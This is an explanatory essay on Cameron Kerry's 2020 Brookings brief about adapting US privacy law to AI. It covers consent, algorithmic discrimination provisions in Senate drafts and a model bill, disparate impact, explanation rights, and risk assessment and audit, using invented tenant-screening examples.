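# Cameron Kerry's "Protecting Privacy in an AI-Driven World" (Brookings, 2020)

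## What the paper proposed and the privacy law it set out to change

*Protecting Privacy in an AI-Driven World* (2020), by Cameron Kerry, is a policy brief on how a United States privacy law should deal with artificial intelligence. The Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, published it on 10 February 2020, when committees in both houses of Congress were trying and failing to agree on a general consumer privacy bill. Kerry argues that Congress can do a good deal about harmful AI without writing a law about AI, because rules on what companies do with personal data would also cover many of the decisions that software makes about people.

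The brief is under 3,000 words long, excluding its 21 notes. It is part of *AI Governance*, a Brookings series led by Darrell West in which scholars identify policy problems that AI raises and propose remedies. Brookings discloses on the paper's page that Microsoft supports the AI initiative that produced it, and that Amazon and Intel give the institution general, unrestricted support. Brookings says no donation influenced the findings. Kerry cites a model privacy bill that Intel drafted, and one of his examples of AI going wrong is a hiring algorithm that Amazon abandoned.

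Kerry was general counsel and then acting secretary of the US Commerce Department, and led work on the Obama administration's consumer privacy blueprint, according to his Brookings staff page, *Cameron F. Kerry*. That blueprint, the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights of 2012, set out principles for companies that handle personal data. Kerry drafted legislation to put it into law, but the proposal came out after he had left government and won little support, as Kerry (2018) recalls in *Why protecting privacy is a losing game today*.

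### The law as it stood

No single federal statute governed what companies could do with personal data in 2020, and none does now. Congress had instead passed separate laws for particular industries and kinds of data, as the Congressional Research Service's *Data Protection and Privacy Law* (2019) explains. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health care providers, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act covers financial institutions, and other statutes deal with children's data online, credit reports and video rentals. The gaps between these laws can look arbitrary. For example, Kerry writes that HIPAA protects the heart-rate data from his smartwatch when he shares it with his doctor, but not when the same data goes to a fitness app.

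The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US enforcer of consumer privacy, fills some of the gaps. Its founding statute prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the agency considers it deceptive for a company to break its own privacy policy. It had brought hundreds of data protection cases by 2019. But the Congressional Research Service lists serious limits on its authority. The statute does not require any particular data practices, and it generally does not reach companies that have made no explicit promises. The FTC generally cannot seek a fine for a first violation. Banks, nonprofits and common carriers (such as telephone companies) are outside its jurisdiction.

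States had begun to write broader laws. California passed the first in 2018, according to the legal scholar Daniel Solove's *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026). It took effect on 1 January 2020, less than six weeks before Kerry's brief appeared. The law lets consumers find out what a business has collected about them, opt out of the sale of that data and, in some cases, have it deleted. Twenty-three states now have comprehensive laws, according to a technology trade association's release, *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (Jones, 2026). Each new state law makes two old disputes over a federal law more important: whether it should displace state law (preemption), and whether individuals should be able to sue companies that break it (a private right of action).

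### Why consent fails

Kerry starts from the premise that the more kinds of data a company holds about a person, the more it can infer, including things nobody had in mind when the data was collected. AI makes this analysis faster and more powerful. His example is facial recognition, which improved quickly because developers could draw on photographs from social media, driver's license registries and surveillance cameras.

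The brief mostly asserts this step without demonstrating it. Mark MacCarthy, a Georgetown University adjunct professor and former software industry lobbyist, had described the mechanism in a Brookings commentary, *How to address new privacy issues raised by artificial intelligence*. Marketers can guess which cat food you buy because other people of your age and neighborhood have revealed what they buy. MacCarthy calls this a "privacy externality," meaning that what others disclose about themselves also exposes you. Machine learning extends such guesses to political beliefs, religion, health and sexual orientation, even for people who have never disclosed them online. The economist Maximilian Kasy argues in *Individual property rights or collective democratic governance* that these externalities make protecting individuals' privacy a different policy from governing data collectively.

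American privacy law was poorly suited to this because it relied on notice-and-choice, under which a company discloses its practices and the law takes the consumer to have consented. In the 1990s, policymakers borrowed the idea from medicine and research, where someone often asks for consent in person. Online, almost nobody reads the notices, and the Brookings paper calls the result a "charade of consent".

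Kerry's 2018 essay makes the case at greater length. When the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the journalist Joanna Stern printed all the privacy notices she received. They stretched further than a football field, and she ended up scanning them for a few specific points. Kerry thinks better drafting would not solve the problem, because a simple notice leaves things out and a complete one is too complex. He does think notices are useful as public statements that regulators and journalists can check a company's conduct against.

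In some places, there is no opportunity to ask people for consent. The brief gives the example of smart traffic signals and the other sensors that self-driving cars need. A pedestrian who crosses the road in front of one has no notice to read and no way to click to consent. The earlier essay gives the example of a smart speaker that picks up a house guest's speech.

In these examples, consent fails when data is collected. Inference is a separate and probably harder problem. A pedestrian who could read every notice and refuse every request still couldn't stop a company from guessing his traits from other people's data. Kerry's brief does not separate the two problems, while MacCarthy's version shows why even a perfect consent form would not be enough. The difference matters less for policy, because both problems are reasons to focus on companies' conduct rather than individuals' choices.

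Solove, in *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy*, argues that AI mostly worsens existing privacy problems and exposes faults that privacy law had all along. That supports Kerry's decision to repair privacy law first. *Protecting Privacy Differently* (2018), an essay by a Columbia University computer scientist, says that European law, too, rests fundamentally on notice and consent. This seems too strong, because the GDPR also lets companies process data on other legal grounds, such as a "legitimate interest". Kerry thinks its strict definition of consent pushes companies toward those grounds.

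### From choice to conduct

Kerry therefore proposed that the law directly regulate what data companies collect, how they use it and with whom they share it. Senior members of both parties had already said that the burden of protecting privacy should move from consumers to businesses, but almost all the bills before Congress still relied to some degree on notice-and-choice.

The bills Kerry discusses refer to algorithmic decisions and do not mention AI by name. These are decisions about a person that software makes or helps to make from personal data (EU law calls them automated decisions). The rule therefore applies to a company because of the data it uses and what happens to the person, regardless of whether its software is a neural network or a simple scoring formula. Much of the debate concerned algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful or unwanted differences in how such decisions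 treat different groups. A company can cause it without recording race or sex, by using a proxy, a data point such as a postal code that stands in for the protected characteristic.

In *Bridging the Gaps*, a much longer Brookings report published in June 2020, Kerry, Morris and colleagues (2020) say they would prefer to avoid consent altogether "in the abstract", but they keep it for sensitive data such as medical information. They reason that without it, Congress would have to write outright limits on the use of such data, which are difficult to define. The consent model has lasted in Congress too. At a June 2026 hearing on a House bill that ties data collection to whatever purposes a company discloses, Representative Cliff Bentz said he often scrolls quickly through policies and clicks "yes", according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).

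### Four indirect routes to algorithms

Kerry lists four kinds of general data rule that he says "could" or "may" affect algorithms, though they aren't written for them. He then turns to measures aimed specifically at algorithms, namely protection against discrimination and duties to disclose, explain, assess and audit.

Duties of fairness or loyalty would discourage uses of data that are "adverse or unfair" to the people it describes. In 2018 Kerry had proposed a "golden rule" under which companies would put those people's interests ahead of their own, much as a trustee must. The June 2020 report proposed a weaker duty, under which companies would have to respect individuals' privacy and use data only for purposes that are reasonably foreseeable in the context of the relationship. A rule of this kind could prevent misuse like that by Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained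 data on some 87 million Facebook users through supposedly academic research. Daniel Weitzner, who helped design the 2012 Bill of Rights, said its similar principle of respect for context would have barred the firm from using research data for political purposes.

Loyalty is also the vaguest of the four. A bank that turns down a loan applicant acts against that applicant's interests, but no one thinks every refusal should be illegal, so "adverse" cannot be the only test. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), a law review article in favor of such a duty, acknowledges that critics want to know whether loyalty means obeying people's wishes or acting in their best interests, and what its limits are.

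Disclosure rules and rights of access would make algorithmic decisions easier to see. Someone who asks an insurer for her file might find a health risk score she never supplied, and could then dispute it. But the file would not necessarily show how much the score counted in a decision.

Internal governance rules might require a company to appoint a privacy officer, plan for privacy when designing products, or carry out an impact assessment, which is a documented study of a system's risks to people. Amazon's hiring algorithm, for example, reproduced the imbalance of a disproportionately male workforce. A reviewer who had to write down what data the system would learn from would have had a good chance of spotting the problem before anyone used it. But a duty to study the risk would not have required Amazon to remove it.

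Limits on collection and sharing usually take the form of data minimization, a rule that a company may collect and use only the personal data needed for a stated purpose. If a weather app may not sell location histories, a data broker cannot combine them with shopping records to work out who attends a mosque or visits a cancer clinic. Of the four, this is the only one that restricts the data from which inferences are made. It is also the only one for which Kerry mentions a drawback, which is that it may sacrifice some of the benefits of large and diverse datasets.

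### Whether privacy law is the right vehicle

That drawback is a bigger problem for the argument than half a sentence suggests. Kerry and colleagues name unrepresentative or incomplete training data as a cause of algorithmic discrimination, so limiting data collection can worsen the discrimination the law is supposed to correct. It can also hide that discrimination. Suppose a lender tests its model on 1,000 past applicants, of whom 20 belong to a minority group. If the model's rejection rate is ten percentage points higher for that group than for everyone else, the difference amounts to two people, too few to tell bias from chance. If the lender never recorded who belongs to the group, it cannot make the comparison at all.

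Kerry had already worried in 2018 that the GDPR's strict limits on purpose and retention might hold back AI and other beneficial uses of data. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, later made a similar point against him in a debate on a federal bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Forward*. Congress could write an exception for bias testing, but the brief does not propose one. Under the flexible standard in *Bridging the Gaps*, which allows processing that is "reasonably necessary" and proportionate, a company could argue that bias testing qualifies, and the FTC or a court would decide whether it does.

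Privacy law does not reach every harm that AI can cause. Kerry separates faults common to all AI, such as false positives or overfitting (learning the quirks of the training examples instead of the general pattern), from problems specific to personal data, and deals only with the latter. A driving system that misses a stop sign, for example, can injure someone without using any personal data. Predictive policing, which Kerry cites as a failure of AI, also falls largely outside his model, because police departments are not companies.

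Before the brief appeared, Brookings and the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, held a discussion for congressional staff, industry and civil society groups. Kerry guided it with Brenda Leong and John Verdi of the Forum. According to MacCarthy's *A Thoughtful Discussion of Privacy Issues Raised by AI and Machine Learning*, one topic was whether privacy is the right lens for AI at all.

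In the Brookings commentary, MacCarthy's own reflections on the session are skeptical. He would leave bias to anti-discrimination law and have lawmakers examine AI one sector at a time, because the risks depend on where a company uses a system. He also asks why new duties should apply to AI and not to older statistical methods. Kerry's focus on algorithmic decisions largely answers this question because it covers both AI and the older methods.

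Another of MacCarthy's examples is harder to answer. Researchers trained facial recognition software on publicly available photographs to predict sexual orientation. Protecting the people in those photographs would do little for the people the software is later used on, who face most of the danger. A law that regulates conduct works better here than one that relies on consent, because a company that runs the software on a person's face is using that person's data. Such a law is much less useful for deciding whether anyone should build the tool, and MacCarthy doubts that Congress should ban the research.

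Kerry (2023) has since acknowledged, in *How privacy legislation can help address AI*, that critics could say he treats privacy law as the answer to every technology problem, having already recommended it for problems of competition and online content. He says it cannot solve every issue that AI presents. He defends recommending it because personal information is fundamental to many of the technologies that worry people, and because a privacy bill had already come a long way through Congress while other AI legislation was only getting started.

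The part about personal information still holds, within the limits above. Speakers on a panel at the free-market R Street Institute also wanted a general privacy law ahead of AI-specific rules, according to the institute's *R Street panelists say enacting a federal privacy law is key piece*. The appeal to legislative progress has held up badly. In September 2026, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP called the chance of a comprehensive law by the end of the year "vanishingly small", as Quinlan (2026) reports in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*.

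## Why discrimination by algorithm was treated as a misuse of personal data

Kerry concedes that discrimination "is not self-evidently a privacy issue". Landlords and employers discriminated long before databases existed, and separate civil rights laws address it. He argues that a privacy law should cover it too because discrimination depends on personal attributes such as skin color, sexual identity and national origin. A company whose software uses those attributes, or more often proxies for them, to decide against someone is using personal information against the person it describes. That affects the person's privacy interest in controlling how others use their information.

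Kerry and colleagues illustrate proxies with research by Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor and former FTC chief technology officer, who found that Google searches for names associated with African Americans were more likely to bring up ads about arrest records. *Statement of David Brody* (2022), testimony to Congress for the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, describes online retailers that set prices partly by a shopper's distance from physical stores. Low-income communities of color had fewer stores nearby, so their residents paid more than people in wealthier, whiter areas.

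Kerry (2020) argues in *Federal Privacy Legislation Should Protect Civil Rights* that privacy law addresses the harm of using information against a person's interests or contrary to what she would expect in the context, and that discrimination "as such" is a separate wrong.

Like a duty of loyalty, this division does not distinguish an ordinary loan refusal from a racially skewed one. The principle behind civil rights law makes the skewed refusal worse, and a right to control information does not supply that principle. Control over information also belongs to individuals, but most algorithmic discrimination shows up only when someone compares groups. Kerry's argument shows that a discrimination rule can belong in a privacy law, but it does not help Congress decide which differences between groups to forbid.

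The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law had taken a more direct approach in the *Online Civil Rights and Privacy Act of 2019* (2019), a model bill it released with the advocacy group Free Press Action. The bill defines "privacy risk" to include discrimination in housing, jobs, credit, insurance, education and health care, alongside financial, physical and psychological harm. This seems a sounder basis because it treats discrimination as one of several ways that processing personal data can hurt people, and so needs no theory of control.

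### Two Senate drafts

Kerry also warns that a new debate over civil rights law could open "a Pandora's Box", because the subject is politically charged and several congressional committees claim jurisdiction over it. Kerry and colleagues point out that in the Senate, the Judiciary, Banking and Health committees oversee most civil rights law, while the Commerce Committee handles privacy. Any change in whom the law protects would raise disputes that can take several elections to settle, as same-sex marriage did.

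Leaving discrimination out of a privacy bill was also risky. A group of 26 civil rights and consumer organizations had asked Congress to prohibit or monitor discriminatory uses of data, and Kerry expected Democrats to listen to them. He thought a bill could not pass unless it at least affirmed that existing civil rights laws apply to algorithms and included some accountability measures.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, introduced one of the two proposals, the Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act (COPRA), in November 2019. It drew on the Lawyers' Committee's model and would have prohibited companies from processing data "on the basis of" race, religion, sex, disability and other listed characteristics in two situations. The first was a company's dealings over housing, employment, credit or education, if the processing "unlawfully discriminates against or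 otherwise makes the opportunity unavailable" to someone. The second was similar treatment in public accommodations, such as hotels and restaurants. The list went beyond existing federal law by including lawful source of income and biometric information, but it omitted age.

Senator Roger Wicker, the committee's Republican chairman, had released a staff draft, the *United States Consumer Data Privacy Act of 2019* (USCDPA). It did not ban discriminatory uses of data. If the FTC learned that a company might have used data in violation of federal anti-discrimination laws, it would "endeavor" to pass that information to the responsible agency. The FTC would also report to Congress each year on these referrals, publish a study of discriminatory algorithms within three years, and write guidance for companies.

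Kerry and colleagues treat the two drafts as agreeing that algorithmic discrimination has a place in privacy law. That reading is generous to Wicker's draft, under which a company that discriminated would not have broken the privacy law and an agency would have had only a weak duty to "endeavor."

### Who could sue

The drafts differed even more on private lawsuits. COPRA would have let individuals sue for up to $1,000 per violation per day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Addressing the Intersection of Civil Rights and Privacy*. Wicker's draft left enforcement to the FTC and state officials.

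In *Endgame Issues*, Gray and Sanderson set out the arguments for and against private lawsuits. Supporters say these suits have been important in enforcing civil rights laws. They worry that a federal agency may lack the resources or political will to act, for example when a violation harms only a few people. Business groups reply that privacy harms are hard to define and measure, and that lawyers paid out of the winnings have an incentive to bring weak class actions. Awards can be enormous, as in 2019, when a class action over robocalls, under a statute that allows up to $500 per violation, produced a $925 million award against the marketing company ViSalus.

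Many victims of discrimination can already sue under federal, state and local civil rights laws. A privacy law that displaced state law or limited private suits might accidentally take those claims away, leaving a rejected tenant, for example, with less protection than before. Kerry therefore insisted that whatever Congress decided on preemption and private suits, it should not impair civil rights laws. The June 2020 report kept this condition and listed state civil rights laws among those a federal statute should preserve.

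### The June 2020 clause

*Bridging the Gaps* included a complete model bill, the *Information Privacy Act* (2020), which combined the two Senate approaches. The bill banned discriminatory processing, as COPRA did, but made important changes to the wording of COPRA's ban. It also required the FTC to send evidence of discrimination to the federal agencies that enforce civil rights law, changing Wicker's "shall endeavor" to "shall transmit".

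The new wording replaced "on the basis of" with "differentiates". A company could not process data in a way that "differentiates an individual or class of individuals" with respect to a protected characteristic if the processing also unlawfully discriminated or reduced the person's opportunity. The change shifts attention from a human decision-maker's reasons to the software's output.

They also replaced COPRA's list of protected groups with a reference to any characteristic protected under the Constitution or federal law, as courts and Congress may interpret or change it "from time to time". This avoided a fight over the list and let protection change along with the rest of the law. Later in June 2020, the Supreme Court held that the ban on sex discrimination in employment covers sexual orientation and gender identity, and Kerry noted that the clause would now cover both. But COPRA's list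 had included "lawful source of income", which a tenant could have used if a landlord rejected them for paying with a housing voucher, and federal housing law has no such category.

The biggest change was a shifted burden of proof, which the authors adapted from a House committee staff draft. Once processing differentiates between protected groups, the company must demonstrate that:

- the processing is "independent of" any protected characteristic;
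- it is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest; and
- no reasonable method of processing could serve that interest with a less discriminatory effect.

Kerry and colleagues argue that the burden should shift to the company because the company, unlike the rejected applicant, can inspect its system. Leaving the burden on the applicant would reward companies for not inspecting their systems. They write that "the algorithm did it" should not be a sufficient defense.

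They trace the provision to the Civil Rights Act of 1991, but their version is tougher on companies. In an employment case under that act, the worker has to point to a less discriminatory alternative, while their provision requires the company to prove that there isn't one.

The clause also has an unexpected gap. The model bill excludes data that an employer collects about job applicants for purposes necessary to their status as applicants, unless the employer combines it with other covered data. The clause might therefore not cover a hiring tool like Amazon's. The Lawyers' Committee had seen this problem, and its own model bill expressly covered applicants' information.

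### An invented example: a tenant-screening score

Suppose a company scores rental applicants using their payment records and postal codes but never asks about race. It approves 540 of 900 applicants from group A (60%) and 360 of 900 from group B (40%).

Under COPRA, the case depends on the words "on the basis of". A postal code linked to an applicant is personal data, and leasing housing is a covered purpose. But the company will say it processed data on the basis of postal codes, not race. If its emails show it chose postal codes because they track race, it will probably lose. Otherwise, the rejected tenant must argue that COPRA covers effects as well as motives. COPRA's reference to making an opportunity "unavailable" helps her because it resembles words in the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court relied partly on those words in 2015 when it held that the act allows disparate-impact claims.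 But the result is still uncertain, and she has to prove her case without having seen the company's formula.

The June 2020 clause makes her start much easier. The 60/40 split shows that the score differentiates, and Kerry and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a disparate-impact showing. The clause sets no minimum gap, so even 51/49 might be enough. (Federal hiring guidelines from 1978 use a rule of thumb that one group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of another's. Here it is two-thirds.)

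The company must make all three showings. It can probably prove a legitimate interest if postal codes help predict unpaid rent. The required search for alternatives is a greater risk to its case. Suppose that without postal codes, the approval rates would be 55% and 45%, and the score would predict unpaid rent almost as well. The company would lose because a reasonable and less discriminatory method existed. This requirement is the part of the clause that addresses proxies, because it makes a company justify using each one rather than leaving it out.

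### What "independent" would have to mean

It is much less clear how the company could show that its processing is "independent of" race. The model bill does not define the phrase, and the question only comes up once the company's results differ by race.

If "independent" means that race is not an input, the company meets the requirement, but so does almost anyone using a proxy for race, which makes the requirement useless.

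It might have its usual statistical meaning, that the chance of approval is the same in both groups:

P(approved | A) = P(approved | B)

Then the company can never win, because 0.6 does not equal 0.4. It must make all three showings, so failing this one would make the other two irrelevant, and any difference in results would be illegal in itself. Kerry and colleagues wanted to avoid this, and they say a company needs a chance to rebut the charge because otherwise differentiating could become "per se discrimination".

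The reading that works best is conditional. Applicants who are alike on legitimate factors should have the same chance of approval whatever their group:

P(approved | payment record, A) = P(approved | payment record, B)

The same 60/40 result can pass or fail this test, as two versions of the invented example show.

| | Good record, group A | Good record, group B | Poor record, group A | Poor record, group B |
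|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 480 of 600 (80%) | 240 of 300 (80%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 120 of 600 (20%) |
| Version 2 | 360 of 450 (80%) | 270 of 450 (60%) | 180 of 450 (40%) | 90 of 450 (20%) |

In version 1, the groups' different payment records account for the whole gap. In version 2, their records are equally good, but people in group B do worse at each level. Postal codes are the most likely cause, and the company fails.

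So a company could sometimes show independence, but only if the law says which factors are legitimate. If postal codes are legitimate, the company will compare applicants with the same postal code and payment record. These applicants always get the same score, so the company always passes. Payment records can also be disputed, since past discrimination may have made it harder for group B to pay on time.

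The company also needs to know who belongs to which group. The model bill allows internal testing to prevent unlawful discrimination, but the exception lifts only the limits in the nondiscrimination section. The company would still have to follow the bill's separate limits on what data it may process.

The House draft required a company to show that its processing was "not intentionally discriminatory". Kerry and colleagues dropped this because intent is hard to assess when software makes the decision with little human oversight. The criticism is fair, but their replacement creates a new problem. Deleting the independence requirement and relying on the other two would probably have worked better.

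### Existing law, the FTC and disparate impact

MacCarthy argued, roughly, that civil rights law already applies to algorithms, so a privacy law need not repeat it. Kerry answers that the older laws assumed human decision-makers, and that working out why software reached a result requires new legal tools. Brody adds that the older laws have gaps. Under federal law in 2022, he said, an online business could charge women more or refuse to sell to Christians. A service that uses a discriminatory algorithm to find potential recruits might also escape the law if it did not meet the legal definition of an "employment agency". MacCleery (2024), in *US Congress Must Restore Fairness Protections to Privacy Bill*, says that enforcement is poor even in housing, employment and credit, where laws do bar discrimination.

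These are good answers, but closing the gaps Brody describes would take a wider clause than the June 2020 one. The model bill kept the word "unlawfully" from COPRA, so if no law stops an online shop from charging women more, the clause probably doesn't either. It would mainly add another enforcer and shift the burden of proof, which helps with MacCleery's complaint more than with Brody's.

Another objection is that the FTC knows little about civil rights law, while the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has decades of experience. Kerry and colleagues accept this and give the FTC a supporting role, in which it would contribute its knowledge of data and algorithms and refer cases to the specialist agencies. This division of work is sensible as long as those agencies want the cases. Kerry and colleagues also want at least 500 more FTC staff for privacy enforcement.

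Kerry recognized in 2020 that disparate impact was contested, and that the Department of Housing and Urban Development had proposed a rule that could make it harder to prove. The federal government has since gone much further. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order directed agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, to give such enforcement low priority and review their pending cases. It also directed the attorney general to look for grounds to override state disparate-impact laws.

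The agencies acted on it. In September 2025 the EEOC moved to close pending worker complaints that rested on disparate impact alone. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules on discrimination by recipients of federal money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed dropping it from its lending rules in November 2025, and HUD proposed dropping it from its housing rules in January 2026.

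An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under the 1991 act, and tenants can under the Fair Housing Act. But the June 2020 design relied on federal agencies to pursue what the FTC found, and advocates had reason to worry about political will. If the FTC now sent HUD a file on the hypothetical tenant-screening score, with a 20-point gap and no evidence of intent, HUD would have instructions to give it low priority.

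That leaves state officials and private plaintiffs, and the report made it hard for plaintiffs to prove their cases. A tenant suing under the nondiscrimination section would have to prove "knowing or reckless disregard", which is difficult against a company that never examined its own score. She could sue instead under the model bill's duty of care, which forbids processing that foreseeably causes illegal discrimination and does not require that state of mind. But only the nondiscrimination section shifts the burden of proof, so under the duty of care she might again have to prove how the algorithm worked.

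## Disclosure, explanation, risk assessment and audit

The Brookings brief describes four accountability measures: public disclosure that a company uses algorithmic decisions, an explanation for the person affected, a risk assessment before use and an audit afterwards. None of them bans any use of data. Kerry expects them to reveal unfair results and to supply documents for discrimination lawsuits. A tenant who has to prove how a score worked, for example, needs records that usually only the company could have, and much of Kerry's program is about making companies create such records.

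### Disclosure

Kerry would replace today's privacy policies with "privacy disclosures", complete descriptions of what data a company collects and how it uses and protects that data. The disclosures would identify the company's significant uses of personal data for algorithmic decisions. They would be mainly for regulators and watchdogs, though consumers could read them too.

In June 2020, Kerry and colleagues proposed separate documents for different readers. Individuals would get short notices with clear choices and could look up a public statement of their rights and the company's practices. Regulators and watchdogs would get a "comprehensive disclosure". The chief executives of the largest data holders would also have to certify each year that their companies had adequate internal privacy controls.

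When an insurer discloses that it scores applicants, a reporter knows where to start asking questions, and the FTC can treat a false disclosure as deception. But the disclosure doesn't show whether the score is fair. The company also decides which uses are "significant", so it may leave out a score that it regards as just advice to staff, and an outsider would have trouble noticing the omission.

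### Explanation

Explainability concerns a particular decision that has already been made. Kerry says it involves identifying the algorithmic decision, reconstructing how the software reached it, and giving the person affected a way to ask about it. Identifying the decision can be hard when a loan officer considered a score along with other factors. Kerry warns that reconstructing a decision made with machine learning can be impossible, and that it gets harder as the methods become more sophisticated. He would therefore require explanations only for decisions that materially affect people's lives.

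Kerry's model is the GDPR. He writes that when an automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the GDPR gives people recourse to a human who can review the decision and "explain its logic".

Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are "based solely on automated processing". It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorized by law. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The word "explanation" does not appear in the article, only in recital 71, part of the regulation's nonbinding preamble. Article 15 separately entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars still disagree about whether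 these provisions amount to a full right to explanation, according to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026).

Kerry's claim was therefore too strong for the text he had in 2020, but the EU's highest court has since moved the law much closer to his claim. An Austrian phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, says that the customer is entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". The explanation must let her understand which of her data the assessment used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result may help. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material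 to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

So European law does guarantee an explanation of individual decisions, through the right of access to information rather than a conversation with a human reviewer. The limit to "solely" automated decisions remains, although the court had already read it broadly in 2023. A credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender or other third party "draws strongly" on it, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides for an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The GDPR may also change, since governments were still negotiating amendments to it in the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus*, a compromise text from May 2026.

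Even a good explanation may not help someone overturn a decision. Suppose a bank approves applicants whose estimated chance of repaying is above 70%. It rejects one applicant at 66% and tells her that she would have passed with $3,000 more in income. She knows how to qualify next time, but not whether this refusal was a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that common explanation methods can at best show that a model errs somewhere among people similar to her. She would have a stronger case if the bank had wrong data about her or had ignored decisive evidence, or if equally good models disagreed about her. The 2025 ruling helps most with wrong data, because she can now find out if the bank's file understates her income by $3,000, and object.

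### Risk assessment

A company would assess a system's design, data and likely effects before using the system. The GDPR requires such assessments for high-risk uses of data. Intel and Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, had each proposed requiring them before any automated decision-making.

Wyden's separate Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019 was narrower. It required companies to weigh the benefits and costs of "high-risk" systems, such as those that make decisions about sensitive aspects of people's lives. It applied to data brokers and to companies with more than $50 million in annual revenue or data on more than a million people. Companies could choose whether to publish their assessments. Neither chamber voted on the bill.

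Kerry says that privacy impact assessments originated in the Privacy Act of 1974, which is wrong, or at best loosely true. That act requires federal agencies to publish notices about their systems of records and to let people see and correct their files, but it does not mention privacy impact assessments. Its closest provision requires agencies to notify Congress and the White House budget office about proposed record systems, so that they can evaluate the effect on privacy. The Internal Revenue Service developed a privacy impact assessment in the 1990s, and section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002 made them a general requirement for agencies. An agency must complete one before it develops or buys technology that handles identifiable information, and must publish it where practicable.

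The mistake does not affect Kerry's argument much, but the 2002 act would have been a more useful precedent for him. It requires the assessment to be done before the purchase and generally to be made public. The proposals for companies mostly kept the early timing and omitted the publication requirement.

### Audit

Audits look back at what a system has done. Kerry notes that some bills would let companies audit themselves while others would bring in third parties, and that methods for auditing machine learning were still developing. He quotes his Brookings colleague Nicol Turner Lee and two co-authors, who want developers to keep asking whether an algorithm will leave some groups of people worse off.

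An audit's result can depend on what the auditor measures. Suppose a score flags rental applicants likely to miss rent. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 in A and 300 in B would miss rent. In both groups, the score flags 75% of those people, and 75% of its flags are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would miss rent | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 375 | 225 |
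| Wrongly flagged | 125 | 75 |
| Would pay on time | 500 | 700 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who would pay | 25% | 11% |

An auditor who checks whether a flag means the same thing in both groups finds no problem. Another auditor, looking at reliable tenants, finds that those in group A are more than twice as likely to lose a home over a false alarm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the identity behind this, which Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017:

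false-alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the group who would miss rent, v is the share of flags that are correct, and m is the share of people who would miss rent whom the score fails to flag. If p differs between groups while v and m are the same, their false-alarm rates must differ, unless the score makes no false alarms. The same conflict arose over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labeled 44.9% of Black defendants high-risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Its developer answered, also correctly, that high-risk labels were about equally accurate for both groups.

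Kerry's brief does not name a measure. If a law doesn't either, a company can choose the one that flatters its system.

### Why combine them, and why scale them

Kerry argues for combining the measures because machine learning is hard to predict beforehand or take apart afterwards, so no single check will catch everything. Amazon's hiring tool illustrates this better than his brief does. The tool had learned from ten years of the company's hiring, and it marked down résumés that contained the word "women's" or named either of two women's colleges. An early review might have caught this, but when Amazon removed the gendered terms, the model used other proxies, and someone had to look at its output to discover them.

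Kerry would scale the duties because many algorithmic decisions hardly matter. The depth of an assessment would depend on the consequences of the decision, the number of people and amount of data involved, and the novelty and complexity of the processing. These factors can conflict. A music app's recommendations may reach 50 million people and do little harm, while a small insurer may use software to refuse treatment to a few hundred. Kerry does not say in the brief which factor should take priority.

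### The June 2020 version

Four months later, Kerry and colleagues turned these ideas into a specific proposal, drawing on the two Senate drafts.

| | COPRA | USCDPA | June 2020 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who studies the algorithms | Companies, except small businesses | The FTC | Large data holders |
| Which systems | Those used in housing, education, employment, credit or public accommodations | Those that may break federal anti-discrimination laws | Those that "may have a significant effect on individuals" |
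| When | Every year | Within three years, for the first report | When considering a new system, then every year |
| Who can read the result | The FTC, on request | The public | The FTC, on request |

The report moved these duties out of the civil rights section because algorithms can also harm people in ways that civil rights law does not cover. For example, a score might wrongly reject careful tenants of every race at the same rate. The report also changed when assessments happen. Under COPRA's annual schedule, a company could launch a system in January and not assess it until December. Kerry considered advance thought "essential", so the report would require an assessment when a company is "considering" a system, followed by annual audits of its results. Companies would have a year to assess the systems they already had.

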